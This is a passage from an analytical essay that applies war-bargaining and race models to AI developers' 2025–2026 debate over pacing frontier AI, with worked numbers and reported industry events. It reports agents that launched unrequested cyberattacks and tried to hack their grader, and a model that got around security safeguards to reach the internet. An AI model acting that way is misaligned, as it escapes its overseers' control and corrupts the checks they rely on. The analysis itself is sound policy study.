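Battles speed this up only if strong rebels survive them more often than weak ones do. When the government is unsure who would win a fight to the finish, as in the middle rows of the table, both types last equally long, so the government learns nothing from its enemy's survival and can learn only from the answers to its offers. Fearon and Jin prove that, as offers speed up, the longest possible war approaches 2*T*, where *T* = ln(1/*A*)/(*ρ* + *λ*<sub>w</sub>). Here *ρ* is the rate at which the sides discount the future, and *λ*<sub>w</sub>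 is the rate at which wars against a weak enemy produce a winner. If strong rebels survive more often, the limit is at most *T*. By the same reasoning, if weak and strong rivals were equally likely to manage a model release, an AI developer would learn nothing from it about who would win the race.

### When accepting an offer is dangerous

In the model so far, an accepted offer ends the war. But no court enforces peace agreements, and S could back out of a deal it regretted. If a weak D accepted 46, S would learn that D was weak and could threaten more war until D accepted 31. D would foresee this and refuse the 46.

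Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, calls this the "ratchet effect", a term from economics. Offering a weak side extra to reveal itself doesn't solve the problem, because the offer would have to make up for all the bad terms that would follow, and a strong side would accept an offer that large and then go back to war. Fearon shows that no offer can attract the weak side alone when *δ* > 1/(1 + *β*), where *δ* is the discount factor and *β* is the weak side's chance of surviving one period of fighting. If that chance is 90%, the condition holds whenever the sides value the next period at more than about 53% of the present one, which they will unless the periods are very long.

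S can still learn by fighting. It makes offers that everyone knows D will refuse, and waits to see whether D survives. Once D has lasted long enough, S makes an offer that either type would accept. Suppose, as before, that S thinks a weak D is twice as likely as a strong one. With binding agreements, S's offers of 39, 46 and 60 would end the war after two battles at most. Without binding agreements, S keeps fighting as long as it thinks the chance that D is weak is above about 43%, and D has to survive four battles to lower S's estimate that far. By then, one army or the other would have collapsed in 88% of such wars.

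For a war in which offers can come very fast, Fearon and Jin put the greatest possible length at

ln(*o*/*o*\*)/(*λ*<sub>w</sub> − *λ*<sub>s</sub>).

Here *o* is the government's initial odds that the rebels are weak, *o*\* is the odds at which it will offer terms a strong group would accept, and *λ*<sub>w</sub> and *λ*<sub>s</sub> are the rates at which wars against weak and strong groups produce a winner. For the government that doesn't know whether it can crush the rebels, this comes to about 13 years, compared with eight and a half when deals are binding. It has so much to gain from crushing a weak group that it keeps fighting until it is about 97% sure the group is strong. If the two rates are equal, the rebels' survival is no evidence of their strength, and there is no limit to how long the war might last.

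These figures assume that a side gets the worst terms it would accept once it has revealed its weakness. Fearon and Jin also try the opposite assumption, that it gets the best terms its enemy would grant. In that case, a sufficiently confident government makes some serious offers at the start, but if the rebels refuse them, a long stretch of fighting without serious offers still follows.

An AI developer could face the same danger. If it readily agreed to a modest limit, its rivals might conclude that it expected to lose, and they could later ask for stricter limits unless something enforced the agreement.

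### Holding out

The quick peace that follows when only costs are hidden may depend on the model's rules for making offers. *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (Langlois and Langlois 2012) lets both sides make, change and accept offers at any moment. When rivals have to take turns, a side that rejects an offer has to endure a delay before the next one, which is a reason to accept now. Langlois and Langlois point out that this reason remains when the turns are very short but disappears when there are no turns. Each side then holds to an extreme position, hoping the other will give in, until much of the war is over. Uncertainty falls over time, but the rivals don't try to narrow their differences. The model leaves out uncertainty about military capability and the possibility of reopening a deal, so a long war without real bargaining doesn't require either.

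In *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado finds something similar when a side may be unable to compromise, for example because it wants revenge. The weaker side may concede at the start. If it doesn't, a war of attrition follows, in which each side would gain if both stopped but prefers that the other stop first. This continues until a rare piece of battlefield information arrives. Then one side concedes at once, or both go back to holding out. The sides learn from the battlefield only occasionally, although a side that keeps holding out may also come to look less able to compromise.

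### Can both sides be optimistic?

In a popular version of the learning account, two overconfident governments fight until the results on the battlefield lower their expectations. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that fully rational governments could not go to war because both were overconfident.

They illustrate the argument with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each also pays a small fee. Alice seems to have a good bet if she rolls a 4, 5 or 6, and so does Bob. But suppose Alice has a 4. Bob will agree only if he has at least a 4, so the best she can hope for is a tie. She should refuse, and Bob should refuse with a 4 for the same reason. Each now knows that the other will play only with a 5 or a 6, which makes a 5 a bad bet too. That leaves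 only the 6s, which would tie, and the fee makes a tie worse than not playing, so they never play.

Governments deciding whether to fight can reason in the same way. If the enemy is willing to fight, it must have seen something encouraging, and each side should lower its own hopes accordingly. Fey and Ramsay prove that no war can result from optimism on both sides, under these assumptions:

- The two governments start from the same prior beliefs and draw every inference that their information allows.
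- War costs more than a settlement, and both know when they are about to fight.
- War happens only if both choose it, because either can get a negotiated settlement instead.
- Neither can gain from a surprise attack, or get better terms by making threats.

Fey and Ramsay can relax the assumption of perfect rationality somewhat, and their result still holds if, for instance, both governments ignore bad news. The assumption that both sides must choose war is more restrictive, since a country under invasion usually can't stop the war just by asking for a settlement. They defend it as a way to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war. If one state can start a war alone, war can occur, but they show that it must then sometimes occur when only one side is optimistic.

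This objection doesn't rule out screening, because a side can gamble on a low offer without being overconfident. But it does make it harder to defend the idea that wars last until two rational sides give up their incompatible hopes. More information can also raise the risk of war at first. In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) shows that a limited number of noisy signals about relative strength can leave it higher than no signals would, although enough signals will eventually reduce it.

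### A war with nothing to learn

Slantchev's principle of convergence is one of the main statements of the learning account, but he later helped argue against relying on that account. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) think it stretches the theory to claim that enemies in almost constant contact need many years to learn enough about each other. They add that nearly every crisis involves uncertainty, but few become wars.

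The main alternative explanation is a commitment problem, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev see a gap there too. If two states fought because they couldn't trust each other to keep a peace, it isn't clear why they could trust each other after the war. The problem goes away if one of them no longer exists or can no longer fight, but by their count, 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. They argue that a theory of war has to explain how the fighting removes the cause of the war.

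In their model neither side has any secrets, but each can gain by attacking while the other is unprepared. Suppose the two sides have 100 between them, counting the prize and their own resources, and every battle destroys 15. Each battle has an even chance of ending in one side's collapse, and a side that attacks an unprepared enemy can't be the one that collapses. An equal peace would give each side 50. A surprise attack is worth about 57, so neither can trust the other to keep the peace, and they fight. If neither has collapsed after four battles, only 40 is left. Peace is now worth 20 to each side and a surprise attack about 19, so the peace holds.

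Either side could prevent a surprise attack at the start if it could credibly threaten a very long war. But both would rather settle as soon as they could, so neither believes the other's threat. They have to destroy a lot by fighting before peace is safe from a surprise attack, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev show that both can end up worse off than if they had given away the whole prize at the beginning.

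This is a serious rival to the learning account because it explains how a war can last for years and still end in a negotiated peace without either side learning anything. Fearon objects that it relies on strong assumptions about how armies fight, and he thinks it can't explain wars in which the two sides seem to have settled because of something they learned.

### The evidence from past wars

Some wars fit the commitment account. From January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, which Fearon attributes largely to their belief that no deal with Hitler would hold. Fearon and Jin argue that if fear of a shift in power were the usual reason for fighting on, wars would normally be fought to the finish. The 67 wars that were not fought to the finish are evidence against that simple version of the commitment account, but not against the version in which destruction makes peace safe.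 Historians of war termination therefore need evidence about what happened during the wars.

The most detailed evidence comes from Min's *Words of War*, which has daily data on battles and negotiations in 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. The enemies were negotiating on only 17% of the days. About half of the wars had more than one period of negotiation, and some had none. Of the 189 periods, about a quarter led directly to peace. This doesn't look much like two sides trading serious offers after each battle.

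Even so, the fighting affected negotiations. Min measures how far the previous sixty days of fighting favored one side. Before 1945, each one-unit increase in this measure made talks about 15% more likely to start and, once started, 27% more likely to produce a settlement. After 1945, a one-unit increase had no clear effect on when talks started, but it more than doubled their chance of producing a settlement.

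Min attributes the change to outsiders, who prompted 23% of negotiations in the earlier wars and 67% in the later ones. Talks that the enemies arranged themselves raised the odds of the war's ending by a factor of almost 12, while talks that outsiders arranged raised them by a factor of less than 3. Governments under pressure to negotiate can do so without wanting peace. During the Falklands War of 1982, for example, Britain negotiated while its forces were on their way to the South Atlantic. Min also finds that after talks fail, the fighting tends to turn in favor of the side that was originally attacked, which suggests that some governments use the time to regroup.

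The Russo-Japanese War is Fearon's best case of a war caused by hidden strength, and it is also the best example here of the learning account. Tsar Nicholas II kept hoping for victory despite a series of defeats. He agreed to negotiate after losing the land battle of Mukden and then the naval battle of Tsushima. The only negotiations took place in the last 5% of the war and succeeded within weeks.

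Min's results support the idea that governments learn from fighting, but they don't show that only beliefs changed. A government that is losing badly may settle because it is running out of soldiers. Min's explanation for the long periods without talks is also close to Fearon's, since it holds that an enemy may take willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Only recent fighting seems to affect negotiations. The balance of all the battles since the start of the war has no clear effect on whether talks begin or succeed. A government estimating its enemy's strength should normally consider the earlier battles too, though it would be right to give them less weight if that strength had since changed.

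Two other studies of many wars also support the view that states learn from fighting. Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, tested several predictions on 104 interstate wars and found support for the idea that what states learn during a war outweighs what they knew before it. Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, used new data on when each country's soldiers died in all the interstate wars in a standard historical list. Settlement became more likely as fighting accumulated, but not after short bursts of intense fighting. Countries were also more willing to make concessions after their results had worsened.

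Weisiger also finds that new leaders with no political ties to the leader who started the war are more likely to take office when the war is going badly, and more likely to end it, especially in autocracies. A government can therefore learn from the fighting even when the leader who started the war does not, but it may have to wait until that leader is replaced.

*Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay 2008) presents a test to distinguish between two kinds of learning. If wars come from mutual optimism, each day of battle should bring the two sides' expectations closer and make peace more likely. If they come from screening, the states that were bluffing should drop out early, leaving only wars between determined enemies, so the chance of peace should rise at first and fall later. Ramsay used US Army data on 379 twentieth-century battles between 35 pairs of warring states, and looked at which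 battles were the last in their wars.

The chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 to 40 days of battle and then fell for a long time. After 250 to 300 days, it was lower than at the first battle. It rose again only in the longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted. Surprising victories and lopsided casualties had no statistically significant effect.

Ramsay concludes that incomplete information may explain the early part of a war, but that long wars have other causes. His data cover mostly Western powers and Israel and leave out naval battles, including Tsushima. The main pattern holds when he removes the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars, but becomes statistically weaker when he allows for differences between individual wars and decades. Commitment problems could cause the later decline, but so could Fearon and Jin's long middle period, in which the sides are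 still learning and are afraid to make offers.

Ramsay's findings are hard to reconcile with Weisiger's finding that more fighting makes settlement more likely. But Ramsay counts days of battle and includes wars that ended in conquest, while Weisiger counts deaths, covers a wider set of wars and looks only at settlements. Both could be right if fighting gradually makes enemies readier to settle, but those who are easiest to satisfy settle early and leave the sample.

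Studies of leaders' decisions give less support to the learning explanation. In *How Wars End* (2009), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 22 important decisions in six major interstate wars. As Fearon and Jin summarize his findings, leaders often kept their demands the same after a major defeat, and sometimes raised them. His main explanations are that leaders didn't trust the enemy to keep an agreement, feared a concession would look weak, and hoped to recover if they held on. The first is a commitment problem. The second is closer to the ratchet effect, in which a leader who has learned that the war is going badly may not dare to show it. This evidence counts more clearly against the idea that leaders steadily lower their demands as they learn than against learning itself.

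The distinction matters to anyone trying to stop a war. Fearon and Jin suggest that if both sides are too optimistic, an outsider might help by giving them better military analysis. If they instead fear that an agreement would expose them to further demands, better analysis will do little, and they need someone who can guarantee the agreement.

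## The view that AI competition will teach rivals enough to agree

For the AI race to end as many wars do, competition would have to teach the rivals something that makes them willing to settle. The best candidate is how dangerous the technology is. None of them knows this yet, so they can learn it together. The argument below is a reconstruction that combines the war models with what AI developers said and did in 2025 and 2026.

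### What rivals learn by building

Rivals that build and release AI systems learn who is ahead, how determined each of them is, and how dangerous or valuable the technology is. Governments at war also learn who is stronger and how determined each side is, but they learn little about what the disputed territory is worth, because they already roughly know. An accident at one AI company, by contrast, gives every company evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

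This matters because rivals who are worried enough can settle without agreeing on who would win. In an earlier example, two states put their own chances of victory at 60% and 65%, and so could find no acceptable split of a prize worth 100. Suppose they are AI developers instead, that racing has no cost except the risk of a disaster, and that a disaster would destroy the prize for both. If the chance of disaster is *h*, the race is worth 60(1 − *h*) to one and 65(1 − *h*) to the other. Those values add up to less than 100 once *h* is above 20%. In general, a bargaining range exists when

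*h* > 1 − 1/(*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the chances of winning that the two sides give themselves. The reasoning is the same as for a war that destroys part of the prize.

A serious incident can take both sides past that point. Suppose each side thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is hard to control. Racing has a 50% chance of ending in disaster if AI is hard to control and a 5% chance if it isn't. In any half-year, the chance of a serious incident short of disaster is 60% if AI is hard to control and 20% if it isn't. The last column of the table gives the sum of the least each side would accept, so a deal is possible only when that sum is below 100.

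| What both sides have seen | Chance that AI is hard to control | Chance that racing ends in disaster | Least the two sides would accept, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 14% | 108 |
| Half a year with a serious incident | 43% | 24% | 95 |
| Half a year without one | 11% | 10% | 113 |
| An incident they blame mostly on one company's carelessness | 23% | 15% | 106 |

Six quiet months leave the two sides further from a deal. That is the right result if AI is easy to control. But even if AI is hard to control, there is a 40% chance of six quiet months, after which the rivals keep racing with more confidence than before.

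The carelessness row assumes that the incident is only 1.2 times as likely if AI is hard to control as if it is not, because a careless company could have caused it either way. Rivals learn together only if they treat an accident as evidence about AI, not just about the company where it happened. If only the more optimistic side blames carelessness, the total is still slightly more than 100, so there is no deal.

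A limit on AI also differs from peace because it shrinks the prize. A province is still there after a ceasefire, but developers who slow down give up profits, and patients wait longer for new medicines. If a limit would shrink the prize by a tenth, the chance of disaster has to pass 28% before the two sides can agree on one, and the incident in the table would not be enough. Rivals who discover that delay would shrink the prize more than they thought therefore need stronger evidence of danger.

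Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so trying to make AI safe by studying them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks developers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they don't.

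If he is right, developers had to build fairly dangerous systems before they could learn what a slowdown was for. But a developer could use the same argument every year to delay a slowdown, since next year's models will probably be more informative than this year's. Those models may also be more dangerous, and the rivals might not survive building the ones that would teach them the most.

### What rivals could settle by talking

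Powell's result on rapid offers suggests which of these lessons require more building. A company may not know how much its rival's leaders fear a disaster. Frightened leaders would accept modest terms and calmer ones would hold out for more, but their company's chance of winning the race is the same either way. Fear of disaster therefore works like the hidden costs in Powell's model, and the companies could settle by talking. The company might never learn how determined its rival was, because it would not need to know after settling.

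Hidden capability is harder to deal with. A company will refuse to freeze development at the level of the public models if its unreleased model is far better than its rivals suppose, but will gladly accept if its next model has disappointed it. Like a used-car buyer, whoever proposes the freeze can't see what the other side has, and the companies most willing to accept are those with the least to give up. Talk alone won't solve this problem, so the companies have to show what they have built or let someone inspect it.

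Even if developers were completely frank with each other, they could not settle questions that none of them can answer yet, such as whether an AI model could build a better successor without human help. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that models could not yet do this but might soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Earlier that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic had to build the models before anyone could measure this, but once METR published the result, every other developer could learn it without building them.

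### What changed people's minds

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones. When the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk asked Amodei what people should learn from this, he said that three to five American companies could already make models at or near the most advanced level, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. He concluded that export controls had become even more important. Anthropic had been following DeepSeek for over a year, so the release probably surprised him less than it did others.

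In the war models, a side that finds its enemy stronger than it had thought usually offers it better terms. It can do little else, because most of the models fix each side's fighting ability at the start. AI rivals can try to change the balance, for instance by denying each other chips. In the AI race, learning that a competitor was close gave one side a reason to compete harder.

News about danger had a different effect in 2026. At Davos in January, Amodei and Hassabis said they would prefer a slowdown if everyone joined it. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued against stopping alone on the grounds that a pause by one developer would only change who was in the lead. A credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped.

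By September Amodei wanted to start slowing down, and he gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack into the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

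An accident at OpenAI thus helped change the mind of Amodei, who heads one of its main competitors. He also asked every other frontier company to act as if the accident had been its own, and pointed out that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. In the table's terms, he was trying to stop the industry from blaming the accident on one company's carelessness.

Neither of Amodei's reasons concerned who was winning or how determined anyone was, so he isn't describing the kind of learning that ends wars in the models of Powell and Slantchev, where one side discovers something the other already knew. A chief executive may also have commercial reasons that he doesn't mention. It is unclear how much his view of a settlement had changed, since he had already favored a mutual slowdown in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible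 and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. That is consistent with what he said in January, when the question assumed that every competitor would stop. He had learned more about the danger but still worried that some rivals might not stop.

Other leaders of the race said they agreed with him. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds Hassabis. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that there was no chance at all of a slowdown and that Musk would never slow down. Musk's praise for the essay doesn't prove Giansiracusa wrong, because it didn't commit Musk to anything.

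### Which signals cost something

By Fearon's standard, a signal is informative only if a company that meant to keep racing would be less willing to send it. Suppose a company's rivals think there is a 30% chance that it would keep to a slowdown. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would publish an essay in favor of slowing down, the essay raises the rivals' estimate only to about 33%. If 60% of sincere companies but only 15% of insincere ones would delay their next model, a delay raises the estimate to about 63%.

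The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, was closer to the essay. Its signatories wanted the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models signed it on the first day. The total later reached 1,386. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* calls the signatories computer scientists in its introduction, but its reference list uses the letter's own description, "employees of frontier AI companies". The difference matters because these employees had more to lose from a slowdown than most academics would.

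Signing may have felt risky to some signatories. A copy of the first day's list, saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. For many others, signing can't have taken much courage. Amodei signed the letter, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The signatories were also asking for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

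In late September six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. It covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that intended to race could sign these terms as easily as any other.

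Two developers did change their conduct. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building its next model, from November until at least January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision.

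Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down than OpenAI's, because OpenAI had a fault to fix and might have stopped for that reason alone. But Anthropic also benefited from its delay. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Losing six weeks is also easier for a company in the lead than for one that is behind. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors thought the delay would be ruinous.

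Anthropic also adopted a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but the company began with 14, which he says may grow. The difference may roughly indicate how much Anthropic is willing to give up while its competitors give up nothing.

His recommendation is definite enough for another company to accept or refuse, unlike what was said in the exchange at Davos. But he offered it as part of an outline for legislation, not as terms for a competitor. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. It is hard to tell which company was asking for more, because one proposal concerns time and the other ability. The companies may also be unable to bargain directly. Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult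 without government support.

Anthropic's most informative step may have been agreeing to give METR's evaluators access like that of employees. A company that keeps its promises loses little by letting evaluators see how it trains its models, but one that means to break its promises risks exposure. Granting access is therefore a more believable signal than an essay, and it doesn't require a long delay.

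Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to improve the industry's safety practices by example. In his view, the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. That seems a fair description of a year in which both leading companies delayed some training but didn't stop.

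Amodei's plan for relations between states looks more like bargaining during war. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls in place, so the pressure would continue during the talks. He also welcomes the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September. If they used it honestly, each could learn about the shared danger from the other's accidents without settling who was ahead. Each would still be tempted to keep quiet about an accident that revealed what its systems could do.

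### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics say AI companies want to slow down out of self-interest. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Karpf observes that by September the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

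The charge can weaken the evidence even if Amodei is sincere. If a leading company would gain from a slowdown whether or not AI is dangerous, other people learn little about the danger when it asks for one. Support from companies that are behind is more informative. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI, yet Altman backed the proposal too. The two large companies could still share an interest in keeping smaller ones out. But some employees of smaller companies, such as Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories, also signed the July letter, and their employers would gain less from rules that protected the leaders.

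Leaders and followers can also disagree about a slowdown even when they agree about the danger. Suppose the leader has 60% of a market worth 100 and its rival has 40%. The leader thinks it has a 60% chance of winning the whole market if the race continues, while the rival thinks its own chance is 50%. A freeze would give the leader 60, which is better than racing if there is any risk of disaster. It would give the rival 40, which is better than racing only if the chance of disaster is above 20%. If both put that chance at 14%, the leader will call for a freeze and the rival will refuse. The rival may well call the proposal self-serving, even though the leader is being honest about the danger.

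Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. A company that is behind, or China, could see that as a reason to refuse. The pacing strategy examined in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* might suit them better. The follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader at some point pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. A leader that offered those terms would risk its lead, so critics would find it much harder to accuse it of protecting its position.

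## The view that each rival waits for the other to stop first

Rivals who agree that a race is too dangerous may keep racing anyway, because each wants the other to stop first. Axios reported in July 2026 that American AI companies feared slowing down alone would give China the lead. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how far such a race would go and under what conditions it would never end.

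An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a simpler game to show why each side might wait. Suppose a country gets 1 for winning the race, -1 for losing it, and -9 if there is a disaster. If both countries pause, each gets 0. A country that builds while its rival pauses will win unless there is a disaster, so pausing is better if the chance of disaster is above 10%. But if the rival builds, pausing doesn't prevent the disaster, and it guarantees defeat if no disaster happens. Above that 10% threshold, each country should therefore make the same choice as the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would build whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits a similar view to Katzke and Futerman, who call the race a trust dilemma.

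The essay concludes that a treaty would need verification and reassurance more than enforcement. But each country chooses only once in this game, so the game can't show how long rivals would wait for reassurance or how much risk they would take while waiting.

### The floor and the ceiling

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they choose to stop. A firm that stops can't start again, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. (*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms pause and restart.) A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. The hazard disappears once both firms have stopped, though their profits continue. Both firms know from the start how the hazard will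 grow, so they learn nothing new about it as they advance.

In the main example, firm 1's profits are

*A* e<sup>*βx*<sub>1</sub></sup> × e<sup>*γx*<sub>1</sub></sup>/(e<sup>*γx*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*γx*<sub>2</sub></sup>),

where *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the two firms' technology levels. The first part is the size of the market, which grows with the firm's own technology. The second is the firm's share of that market. With *γ* = 1, two firms that are level get half each, and a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73%. Let *β* be 0.3, and let the hazard be 0.2 at first and grow at a rate *κ* of 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh don't say how long a unit of technology takes to build, but suppose it takes a year.

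When the two firms are level, a firm that went on while its rival stood still would raise its profits at a rate of 0.8. Of this, 0.3 would come from the growing market and 0.5 from the customers it took. It would want to go on as long as the hazard was below 0.8. The hazard reaches that level after

(1/*κ*) ln((*β* + *γ*/2)/0.2) = (1/0.4) ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 3.5 years.

From then on, a firm would rather stop even if its rival stood still and let it take the customers. So if one firm stops at 3.5 years, the other will stop too. Each firm knows this and can safely stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if firms see each other's stops immediately, no equilibrium takes the technology past this ceiling. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm could gain by changing on its own.)

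Every race also has a minimum length of about 1.9 years, which is how long a firm would continue if its rival had never advanced. Such a firm would soon have most of the customers, and so would have less to gain from going further. It would stop when 0.3 + 1/(e<sup>*t*</sup> + 1) had fallen to the level of the hazard. The last firm to stop in any race always has at least this much reason to continue.

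In this example the two firms stop together at the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh don't calculate how this affects the firms, but the figures below follow from their formulas if the firms discount the future at 10% a year. The whole market is worth 100 if neither firm ever advances.

| What the firms do | Value to each firm | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ever advances | 50 and 50 | 0% |
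| Both stop after 1.0 years | 53 and 53 | 22% |
| Both stop after 3.5 years | 36 and 36 | 78% |
| One never advances, the other stops after 1.9 years | 10 and 85 | 44% |

The race leaves both firms worse off than if neither had begun. The best time for them to stop together is after one year, but if one firm stopped then, the other would continue alone until about 2.3 years. Each firm wants to continue even if its rival stops, until the ceiling, where each wants to stop if the other does. So even firms that see everything and trust each other completely stop only after running a 78% risk of disaster.

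Greater danger does restrain the developers. If the hazard started at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling would fall to 1.7 years and the total chance of disaster to 63%. An incident could have this effect if it convinced both developers that AI was twice as dangerous as they had thought, although developers in the model never revise their estimates.

If a small lead wins most of the market, one firm may give up early while the other continues alone but stops short of the ceiling. In the cases that Fudenberg and Koh plot, this happens when *γ* is above about 1.8. They also rule out both firms stopping together before the ceiling, because either firm would gain by waiting a moment longer and continuing alone.

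The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that the danger disappears when both firms stop. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh instead let the hazard stay at the level it had reached when the firms stopped, so stopping only keeps it from rising further. A firm then compares its gain from continuing, 0.8, with λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the speed at which it is rising and *r* is the discount rate. In the example this ratio never exceeds 0.4, so the ceiling disappears. If existing AI systems could cause the disaster, developers have much less reason to stop than the main model implies.

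### When a stop takes time to notice

A firm that stops may have to wait for its rival to notice. In the meantime, the rival takes the firm's customers and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as random. The rival eventually learns that the firm has stopped, but not when it stopped. Until then, the rival can't tell whether the firm is still racing or has already stopped.

They illustrate this with a simpler example, in which the hazard is always 1 a year, so disaster comes after an average of one year of racing. A firm's own progress raises its profits by a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by a rate of 0.25. The hazard is greater than the gain from continuing, so each firm would stop immediately if it knew the other would too. If both stopping now is worth 100 to each firm, racing forever is worth only about 12.

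Racing forever can still be an equilibrium if news travels slowly enough. The slowest rate of detection that rules it out is

*ru*/(λ − *u* + *v*),

where *u* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *v* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With these numbers it is 1/15, which corresponds to an average lag of 15 years. That is a very long time. With a lag of 15 years, there is a 94% chance that disaster would strike before the rival noticed, yet stopping first would still be worth as much as racing on, because racing on is certain to end in disaster. If the hazard and both profit rates were ten times smaller, the limit would still be 15 years. Slow news alone is therefore a weaker obstacle than it seems, as long as each firm is sure that the other will respond when it notices.

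Faster detection leads to a war of attrition. The second firm to stop does better, because it keeps taking customers until it notices that the first has stopped. With an average lag of half a year, the second firm gets about 81 and the first about 63. A shorter lag reduces the advantage of stopping second but not the loss from both racing for another week. A firm will therefore keep racing only if it expects its rival to stop soon, roughly within one lag in this example.

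Fudenberg and Koh prove that if detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in finite time and the race passes the ceiling by an average amount at most proportional to the lag. They assume that the harm from a rival's progress does not fade away as technology advances, and that neither that harm nor the hazard grows without limit. Their result doesn't cover the example with a ceiling of 3.5 years, because the hazard there keeps rising, which violates the second assumption.

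The constant-hazard example meets both conditions, but the guarantee is fairly weak. The formula applies only when the average lag is less than about 20 days. It limits the average overshoot to about 15 days when the lag is one day, and to about five months when the lag is one week. The actual overshoot could be much shorter. For average lags between about 20 days and 15 years, the race is sure to end unless disaster strikes first, but the formula does not limit how long that takes.

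### Rivals who might never stop

So far each firm has been sure that the other would stop if it saw a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops. They call this type "crazy" and the other type "rational". In their July draft, they used the convenient name "trust" for a firm's belief that its rival is rational.

A company whose leaders think the danger is tiny would never stop, and neither would a government that would rather risk a disaster than lose. Such rivals don't have to be crazy in the ordinary sense. American developers who expect China to continue whatever they do are treating it as a rival that never stops.

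Take the constant-hazard example again, with an average detection lag of two years. These are the values of the possible outcomes to a rational firm:

| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 100 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm waits for confirmation before stopping | 54.5 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops when it notices | 32.4 |
| Both race forever | 11.8 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 7.4 |

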